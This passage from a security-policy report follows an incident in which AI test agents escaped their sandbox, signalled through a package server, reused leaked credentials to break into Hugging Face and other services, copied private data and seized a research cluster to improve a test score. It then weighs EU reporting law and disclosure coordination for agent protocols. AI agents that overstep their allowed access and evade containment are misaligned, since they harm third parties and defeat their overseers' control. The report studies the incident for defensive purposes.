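| Who needs it first | JFrog, then everyone who runs Artifactory | Hugging Face, its users and owners of other affected accounts |
| Reason to wait | Attackers could use a flaw before there is a patch | Facts may be uncertain, and an intruder may still be active |
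| What recipients do | Install an update | Replace credentials, check logs and remove the intruder |
| First private report | 6 July | 20 July |

OpenAI followed the usual procedure for disclosing the vulnerabilities in Artifactory. It reported the first flaw to JFrog a day after opening its investigation, and later reported others. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI referred to Artifactory only as a third-party package service, and it named the product a week later. By then, as Willison noted, JFrog's release notes for version 7.161.15 credited OpenAI with eight CVEs. Hugging Face could repair the flaws in its own service before telling anyone, so those flaws did not require the same procedure.

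OpenAI blocked the first flaw in Artifactory, but the agents found another way onto the internet within two days of the rebuilt server coming back online. The message board wasn't a vulnerability in the usual sense because, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, JFrog never explicitly designed Artifactory to keep its users from communicating. Another AI company whose agents share a package server would want to know that they could communicate through it, but it wouldn't find this in a CVE record.

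The incident also affected people who had no flaw to fix. OpenAI found that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services and said it would notify the services' owners directly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first treated the event mainly as a security matter and later as a case of misalignment, in which models pursue a goal by means their developers didn't intend. A security team might close such a case after patching the servers, but an alignment team would also have to change the model or its training.

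### What EU law would require

The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026, so they did not apply in July. They cover manufacturers of products with digital elements, which include software and devices. A manufacturer must report a flaw in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, or a severe incident that affects the product's security. The report goes through a single platform to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

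The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification.

If the same events happened today, this duty could fall on JFrog, as the maker of Artifactory. It would not fall on OpenAI for running Artifactory, because OpenAI was a customer. It also wouldn't normally cover the Hugging Face website, because a hosting service counts as a product under the Act only if it is the remote part of one. The EU's NIS2 directive, which sets similar deadlines for cloud providers and other important services, would more likely apply to Hugging Face.

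Even JFrog's duty to report is open to argument. The Act defines an actively exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used without the system owner's permission. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as believing that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". Legislators probably didn't anticipate an agent that attacks a company to get a better test score. Regulators should count such attacks as active exploitation, since the flaw endangers other customers whatever the first intruder's motive.

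The EU AI Act has two separate duties to report serious incidents:

| | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The system's provider | The model's provider |
| To whom | The national market surveillance authority | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | Usually 15 days, or less for deaths and the gravest disruptions | "Without undue delay"; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the voluntary code of practice |
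| Start | In practice 2 December 2027 for most systems, under the postponement that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |

The high-risk duty would not apply to this case even after it takes effect. It covers AI systems on the EU market for listed uses, such as hiring or medical devices, and an internal hacking test is not a listed use.

The duty for general-purpose models comes closer to applying, but Constantin reports that it may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the activity. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its release, and OpenAI never intended to release this one. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already a commercial product, so OpenAI would find it harder to claim the exemption for that model's share of the activity. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter account with the same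 title as the METR report, estimates that share at roughly 5%.

The Act's definition of a serious incident is a further obstacle because it requires consequences such as death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in that Hugging Face contained within days might not qualify. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, covers serious cybersecurity breaches more directly, so it gives the strongest grounds for expecting a report, though only about the minor participant. EU lawmakers could close the gap by making the duty depend on harm outside the company, whether or not it had released the model.

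All these deadlines run from when a company becomes aware, and it is hard to say when OpenAI did. One team saw forbidden internet access in May, on-call staff understood more on 27 June, and nobody connected the agents to Hugging Face until 20 July. A company with poor internal communication could therefore get extra time to report. Regulators could prevent this by starting the deadline when any responsible employee confirms the activity.

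### The Linux Foundation's draft rules

The Linux Foundation is trying to address some of the same issues with voluntary guidelines. Tarre (2026), in *Linux Foundation seeks AI security incident sharing rules*, reports that on 5 August the foundation asked for comments on a draft called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). It is developing the draft with the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations. Contributors include Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Cisco, Red Hat and CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike also advised OpenAI on its investigation.

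Under the proposal, organisations would report incidents and near misses confidentially. The exchange would analyse the reports, notify affected parties, look for safeguards that keep failing and publish recommendations. SAFE was still a draft in August, and even a final version would be voluntary.

The draft's most useful feature is that it covers near misses. On 5 July OpenAI had a compromised server and agents that communicated without permission, but the break-in at Hugging Face had not yet happened. EU law would probably not have required a report at that point. A confidential notice through SAFE could have prompted other companies to check their package servers and Hugging Face to search for exposed credentials. Five days later, agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own platform.

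This assumes that companies would report events that embarrass them. Tarre's incomplete list of the alliance's members doesn't include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Companies may also fear lawsuits, and The Record expected the break-in to raise questions about liability. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that harsh findings might discourage AI companies from inviting outside investigators, and say this concern influenced some of their editing. SAFE would need to keep reports confidential without giving companies a way to avoid telling victims.

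### Early warning and the risk of leaks

In 2023, when the Cyber Resilience Act was still a proposal, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that its 24-hour rule would give government agencies a running list of unpatched flaws. Spies or criminals could steal the list, and governments could use it for their own espionage. The final Act reduces this risk by requiring little technical detail in the first warning and by letting a national response team delay forwarding a report in exceptional cases. The risk remains, especially for a flaw in a product as widely used as Artifactory.

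Early reports can also be wrong. On 16 July Hugging Face said it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customer data. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public tracker, stated that no customer data was stolen. But OpenAI's August report describes agents copying rows from private datasets and downloading a 731 MB private file from a user's account. Tracker operators need to mark any early statements they repeat as provisional and correct them later.

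In this case, the benefit of early warning outweighed the risk. Attackers could learn little of use from Hugging Face's notice because the company had already fixed the flaws described in it. The notice also prompted OpenAI to contact Hugging Face the next day.

More private detail at that point might also have helped OpenAI. If Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's server in its logs and mentioned it on 17 July, OpenAI could have stopped the tests two days before agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. An address and an account name would have been enough to connect the cases, and neither would have revealed an unpatched flaw. Companies can reasonably withhold details of a flaw until there is a fix, but they should privately send such identifying information within a day to anyone it points to, even if they aren't yet sure what happened.

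## Extending disclosure and monitoring to agent-to-agent protocols

Two companies had to compare evidence to explain the Hugging Face break-in. A flaw in A2A's specification could involve many more. The Agentic AI Foundation counts over 150 organisations that back the protocol, and their agents may all follow the same faulty rule. Nobody seems to have published a complete procedure for handling such a flaw, but most of the parts needed for one exist.

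In the table below, "inference" marks a step that follows from the cases so far but that no A2A document seems to require.

| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a contact | The finder looks for a security policy or a security.txt file | Existing practice |
| | The finder reads a security contact in the Agent Card | Inference |
| 2. Report | The specification's maintainers receive a private report and bring in the SDK teams | Existing practice at MCP |
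| 3. Set a date | Everyone accepts an embargo with a fixed end | Existing practice, with formal rules in a published proposal |
| 4. Correct the rule | The maintainers draft new wording in private, with a test that every SDK must pass | Inference |
| 5. Prepare fixes | A coordinator tracks each SDK separately | Published proposal |
| 6. Publish | The new specification, the finished SDKs and machine-readable advisories come out together | Existing practice for ordinary software, inference for A2A |
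| 7. Watch | Researchers look for attacks and outdated agents | Existing practice for servers, inference for agents |
| 8. Withdraw trust | Clients stop sending sensitive tasks to agents that haven't updated | Inference |

Step 4 has to come before step 5 because if several teams each guess at a missing rule, some may guess wrong, and their agents may no longer work together. A shared test would also catch a failed fix before release. Nobody caught the one in Langflow 1.8.2 before it was released.

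### A contact that software can find

A security.txt file gives a website's security contact and the date that information expires. It sits at a standard address, in the same folder where an A2A agent normally serves its Agent Card, so a program that has found the card can look for the file too. An agent's owner could add one without waiting for a new version of A2A.

The file works less well when many companies run agents on one cloud platform, because it may name the platform's security team instead of the agent's owner. A contact in the Agent Card would solve this, but the card has no field for one. The closest field in version 1.0, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, is an optional entry for the provider. In the Agentic AI Foundation's sample card, that entry contains only an organisation's name and web address.

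A2A's maintainers could add a security contact to the provider entry in the agent card, or define it first as an extension. If the owner signs the card, the signature would also protect the contact from tampering. If the agent is malicious, the contact is no help, and a finder would have to report the agent to the hosting company or through the catalogue that lists it.

Companies also need someone to answer vulnerability reports. Those that have never handled one can start with CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the agency published in July with the NSA and partners in Japan and the Netherlands.

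### CERT/CC's Vultron model

After a report arrives, several SDK teams may be at different stages of handling it. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022), written on behalf of CERT/CC, proposed common rules for this situation so that organisations with different tools and policies could handle one case together.

Under CERT/CC's *Vultron Process Models*, each participant keeps three linked records. One tracks the report from receipt through checking to acceptance, postponement or closure. Another tracks the embargo, which can be absent, proposed, active, under revision or over. The third records six yes-or-no facts about the case. Three apply to each vendor separately: whether it knows about the flaw, has a fix ready and has deployed it. The other three apply to everyone: whether the flaw is public, exploit code is public and anyone has observed attacks.

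A change in these facts limits what participants may do about the embargo. CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Interactions with the RM and EM Process Models* gives the rules:

| Event | Starting an embargo | Continuing an embargo |
|---|---|---|
| The first vendor learns of the flaw | Should begin as soon as possible | Allowed |
| A vendor has a fix ready | Should not happen | Allowed, but participants should prepare to end it |
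| A vendor has deployed its fix | Should not happen | Should end |
| The flaw or an exploit becomes public | Forbidden | Must end |
| Someone observes attacks | Forbidden | Should end, with room for judgement |

Participants may extend an embargo so that slower vendors can catch up, even after others have a fix. They also have room to judge whether an attack warrants publication, because a narrow attack may mean that few people know about the flaw. Publishing it could then help other attackers more than defenders.

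CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* requires a definite end date and forbids repeated extensions that would keep a flaw secret indefinitely. An embargo is a voluntary agreement, so any participant can leave, though others may exclude them from later cases. CERT/CC's *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case* says that participants who propose different dates should accept the earliest and then discuss the later ones as possible revisions. This avoids a long negotiation during which nobody has promised to keep the flaw secret. A new participant should receive the report only after accepting the existing terms.

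The A2A conversation flaw that Lotfi and colleagues described was public by March 2026, when a developer discussed it on GitHub. Under these rules, no embargo could begin after that, so the maintainers could only warn developers and clarify the specification.

While a flaw is still secret, the specification's maintainers would count as an additional vendor, and the SDK teams could not finish their fixes until the maintainers had corrected the rule. Vultron fits less well when a fix protects nobody until several companies have installed it, as with a signed record of who requested a payment. A coordinator would therefore have to track which SDKs have a fix and which pairs of SDKs work together under the new rule.

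CERT/CC's *The Vultron Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Protocol* describes the project as research that is "not yet ready for production use". That warning applies mainly to the software, so A2A's maintainers could follow the embargo rules now and record the six facts in a private spreadsheet.

### Five SDKs and one publication date

Vultron allows an extension for slow vendors but gives no formula for deciding how long it should be. Suppose an undisclosed A2A flaw affects five SDKs, whose teams need 10, 14, 30, 45 and 80 days to fix it. A team that finishes early holds back its release, because the patch would reveal the flaw. On the publication date, the teams that have finished release their fixes, and the slower teams release theirs when they can.

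If the coordinator publishes on day 10, the other four SDKs go without a fix for 4, 20, 35 and 70 days, or 129 SDK-days in total. Someone outside the embargo might also find the flaw independently during the first 10 days. At an assumed rate of 1% a day, the chance of this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

| Publication | SDKs with a fix | SDK-days without a fix after publication | Chance of rediscovery before publication |
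|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 1 | 129 | 10% |
| Day 45 | 4 | 35 | 36% |
| Day 80 | 5 | 0 | 55% |

The slowest team isn't unusually slow by industry standards. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

To compare the dates, the coordinator has to put both dangers in the same unit. If an attacker rediscovers the flaw during the embargo, all five SDKs are exposed until publication, including those with a finished fix that nobody can install. With a publication date of T and a daily rate of r, the expected number of days between rediscovery and publication is T − (1 − (1 − r)ᵀ)/r. For day 80 at 1% a day, this is 24.8 days, or 124 SDK-days across the five. Adding the SDK-days after publication gives the expected total exposure:

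| Assumed rate of rediscovery | Publish on day 10 | Publish on day 45 | Publish on day 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 129 | 36 | 3 |
| 1% a day | 131 | 78 | 124 |
| 5% a day | 139 | 170 | 302 |

Of these three dates, day 80 is best if the rate is below about 0.36% a day, day 45 is best between that and about 3%, and day 10 is best above 3%. During a case, the coordinator should keep waiting while the share of SDKs without a fix is larger than the chance that an attacker already knows the flaw. Just before day 45, two of the five SDKs (40%) still lack a fix, compared with a 36% chance that an attacker has rediscovered the flaw. Just after day 45, only one SDK (20%) lacks a fix, so waiting longer would expose the users of four SDKs to protect the users of one.

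The lowest rate in the table comes from an older estimate, cited by Lbath and colleagues, for flaws that their finders kept secret. Recent reports suggest much faster rediscovery. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, told the oss-security mailing list that Samba gets more than one report for perhaps a third of its valid security bugs. He didn't say over what period, but the rate would be about 0.9% a day if the repeat reports arrived within 45 days, and about 0.45% if they took up to 90 days. Greg KH (2026), a Linux kernel maintainer, wrote that different groups report the same kernel flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix, but he didn't say what share of flaws this happens to.

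CPANSec, which assigns CVE identifiers for Perl packages, acted on this concern in April 2026 by cutting its default embargo from 28 days to 14, though authors can ask for more time. If the chance of rediscovery is 1% a day, the change would lower the chance of rediscovery during the embargo from about 25% to 13%.

But these repeat reports come from people who told the maintainers. If only a quarter of the people who rediscover a flaw would use it to attack, a 1% daily rediscovery rate gives an attack rate of about 0.25% a day, and day 80 becomes the best date. Another reason to wait, from Bagnall, is that language models make it easier to turn a patch into an exploit. A day of public exposure may therefore be worse than a day on which one attacker knows about an undisclosed flaw. If it is more than about 2.3 times as bad, day 80 beats day 45 even at a 1% daily attack rate.

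Other facts support an earlier date. The calculation assumes that users can do nothing until their SDK has a fix, but developers could protect themselves against the conversation flaw by checking who owns each conversation. It also counts every SDK equally, although one with few users should not delay protection for everyone else. A coordinator could instead weight each SDK by the estimated number of agents built on it.

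The participants should also revisit the disclosure date as reports arrive. CERT/CC advises vendors to consider speeding up their work when others keep finding a flaw independently, so a second report during the embargo is a good reason to turn down an extension. CERT/CC's *Early Termination* warns that leaks and independent discoveries can end an embargo without notice, so the participants need a draft advisory from the start.

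### Advisories for software to read

On the day a flaw is published, thousands of companies have to find out whether it affects them. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a standard format for advisories, with fixed fields for the affected products and versions, the severity and the remedy. A company's scanner can compare these fields with a list of the company's installed software, so nobody has to read every advisory.

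A scanner would raise many false alarms about a flaw like the one in A2A conversations, because it would flag every agent built on an affected SDK, including those whose developers had already written their own ownership check. Suppliers can address this with a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, a short declaration that a product is affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A hotel company could publish a "not affected" statement that gives its ownership check as the reason.

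VEX would be particularly useful for A2A because clients can't see which SDK another company's agent uses. The travel company can't scan the packages on the hotel's server, but it could fetch the hotel's VEX statement automatically. The industry would first have to agree on how a VEX statement identifies a hosted agent, perhaps by the address and signing key in its Agent Card.

A signature shows who made a VEX statement, but the statement may still be wrong. Companies should keep the evidence for a "not affected" claim, such as the result of the shared test from step 4, so that a large customer can ask for it.

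### Refusing outdated agents

Some owners will never update their agents. A client can refuse to work with outdated agents, but only if it can identify them. Clients wouldn't detect a security fix released as version 1.0.1, so the maintainers should release it as 1.1, even if the change is small. Clients could then require 1.1 for tasks that involve payments or personal data.

An agent can declare support for 1.1 without following the corrected rule. A company could check an important supplier's agent by using two test accounts and trying to enter one account's conversation from the other. It would need the supplier's permission, just as researchers need permission before calling tools on someone else's MCP server.

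Suddenly cutting off agents that use an old version of A2A would break services that people rely on, because companies can take months to adopt a new version. A gradual withdrawal would be safer. On publication day, clients could warn their operators about agents still using the old version. A month later, clients could stop sending those agents credentials, and after three months they could refuse them altogether. Attacks would justify a faster timetable.

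Each client's operator should make the final decision about whether to disconnect from an outdated agent. A shared catalogue can label agents as outdated, but if that label automatically disconnected them everywhere, one mistake or forged notice could cut a company off from all its customers.

### Watching agents without reading everyone's messages

Internet scans, honeypots and logs can all be adapted to agents. None of the four methods below would be enough alone, and the more informative ones collect more private information.

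| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans of public Agent Cards | Old protocol versions, unsigned cards, new addresses | Private agents and anything behind the card | Low for each card, higher for a combined list |
| Decoy agents | Attempts to enter conversations, inject instructions or reuse credentials | Attacks aimed at a particular company | Honest agents may send real customers' data by mistake |
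| Signed change logs | Changes to a card, or different cards shown to different clients | Changed behaviour behind the same card | Reveals when a company adds or alters an agent |
| Traces of delegation | Which agent passed a task to which, and with whose authority | Anything an agent does without recording it | High, since traces show who deals with whom |

Like Censys's scan for MCP servers, a scan of public agent cards reads what an agent publishes without giving it a task. Red Hat warns that a card can expose sensitive information about an agent, and notes that the specification calls for access controls. Even a harmless-looking skill can be revealing. For example, a bank whose public card offers to analyse one particular company's accounts may have disclosed a takeover plan. Researchers should publish totals and send details only to the agents' owners.

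Decoy agents would need a small working model, which the Danish Ollama decoys lacked. An agent attack may take several turns of conversation, so a stock reply would end it early. Researchers could also run a decoy client that gives a chain of agents a fake payment credential, then watch for attempts to use it elsewhere. This could detect the credential theft that Lotfi and colleagues described. An attempt would show that the credential had leaked somewhere along the chain, but finding the agent responsible would take repeated tests with different chains.

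A signed change log would work like the public logs of website certificates that browser makers already use. Whenever an owner changed an Agent Card, the log would add a hash of the new card, and nobody could later remove or rewrite the entry. A client could then ask its operator for approval if a familiar agent had a new address or signing key. Kraishan found such moves in the MCP registry. A2A's SDKs already include functions for signing and checking cards.

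Traces of delegation would be the most useful records in an investigation. If the travel agent, hotel agent and payment agent all recorded the same task number, their owners could reconstruct how a credential moved between them. Signing these records should be mandatory. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) tested another protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol, which lets developers choose whether to enforce signatures on messages. The paper found that this choice led to serious flaws in integrity and confidentiality.

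Each company could keep its own traces for a limited time, leave out the content of messages, and share the entries for a single task when there is evidence of an attack, so nobody would need to gather the traces in one place. OpenAI and Hugging Face could have connected their cases sooner with an address and an account name, and a trace would not have to contain much more than that.

Scans and change logs are the best place to start, because they use information that owners have already published or could publish with little effort. Traces can be added only after A2A has a standard field for the original requester.

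### Who would run it

A2A connects companies that have no obligations to one another, but the Agentic AI Foundation, which owns the protocol and also hosts MCP, could run such a process. MCP's Security Interest Group already works with SDK teams on coordinated advisories. The MCP project has also asked the group to consider how clients should treat servers that change after approval, and what tamper-evident records of tool calls should contain. The group also works with outside bodies, including OWASP and the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group.

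Expanding that group to cover A2A would be quicker than founding another one. Its monthly calls and published notes work for designing standards but not for handling embargoed flaws, so the foundation would also need a small private team with a contact for each SDK. That team should warn the maintainers of other agent protocols when their protocols may have the same flaw.

The foundation can't force a hotel company to update its agent. Vultron doesn't need that power, because it treats participants as independent and relies on their wanting to be included in the next case. Refusal by clients would put more pressure on owners who take no part in disclosure.

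A shortage of people is the more serious difficulty. Stanley described OpenStack's process in April 2026 as "bursting at the seams", and a formal process with more participants could add to the work. Software could handle some of that work. Under Vultron, a vendor sends a standard message when it receives a report, has a fix ready or deploys the fix, so a coordinator wouldn't have to email each team for updates. The FLARE-AI form designed by Longpre and colleagues could deliver the first report.

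Neither tool can decide whether a flaw is real or settle a dispute about dates. Coordinators should therefore reserve the full process for flaws that several SDKs share, and send bugs in single products to their vendors. They could also accept only reports that have been checked. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed 58% to 94% of the flaws in curated reports, but only 5% to 26% of those reported in bulk. The programmes covered different software and kinds of flaws, so checking explains only part of the gap. Even so, the companies that profit from A2A would probably protect more users by paying for two or three coordinators than for another bug search.

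A2A lets companies hide how their agents work, which limits what any coordinator or monitor can learn. A client can test whether an agent rejects a stranger's message, but not whether it keeps a copy of a customer's passport. Better monitoring won't remove that limit while A2A allows this secrecy. Clients can reduce the damage by sending less data and issuing credentials that expire quickly and work for only one task.

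Lists of agents and flaws could also help attackers. Anyone can already collect public Agent Cards, so keeping a researcher's list secret would delay a capable attacker only briefly. A list that matches named agents to a flaw they haven't fixed is far more dangerous, and researchers should give each owner only its own entry. Embargoed reports need the same caution. Vultron's decentralised design helps because each participant can hold only the cases it is working on, so an intruder who breaks into one participant's systems doesn't get everyone's unpatched flaws.
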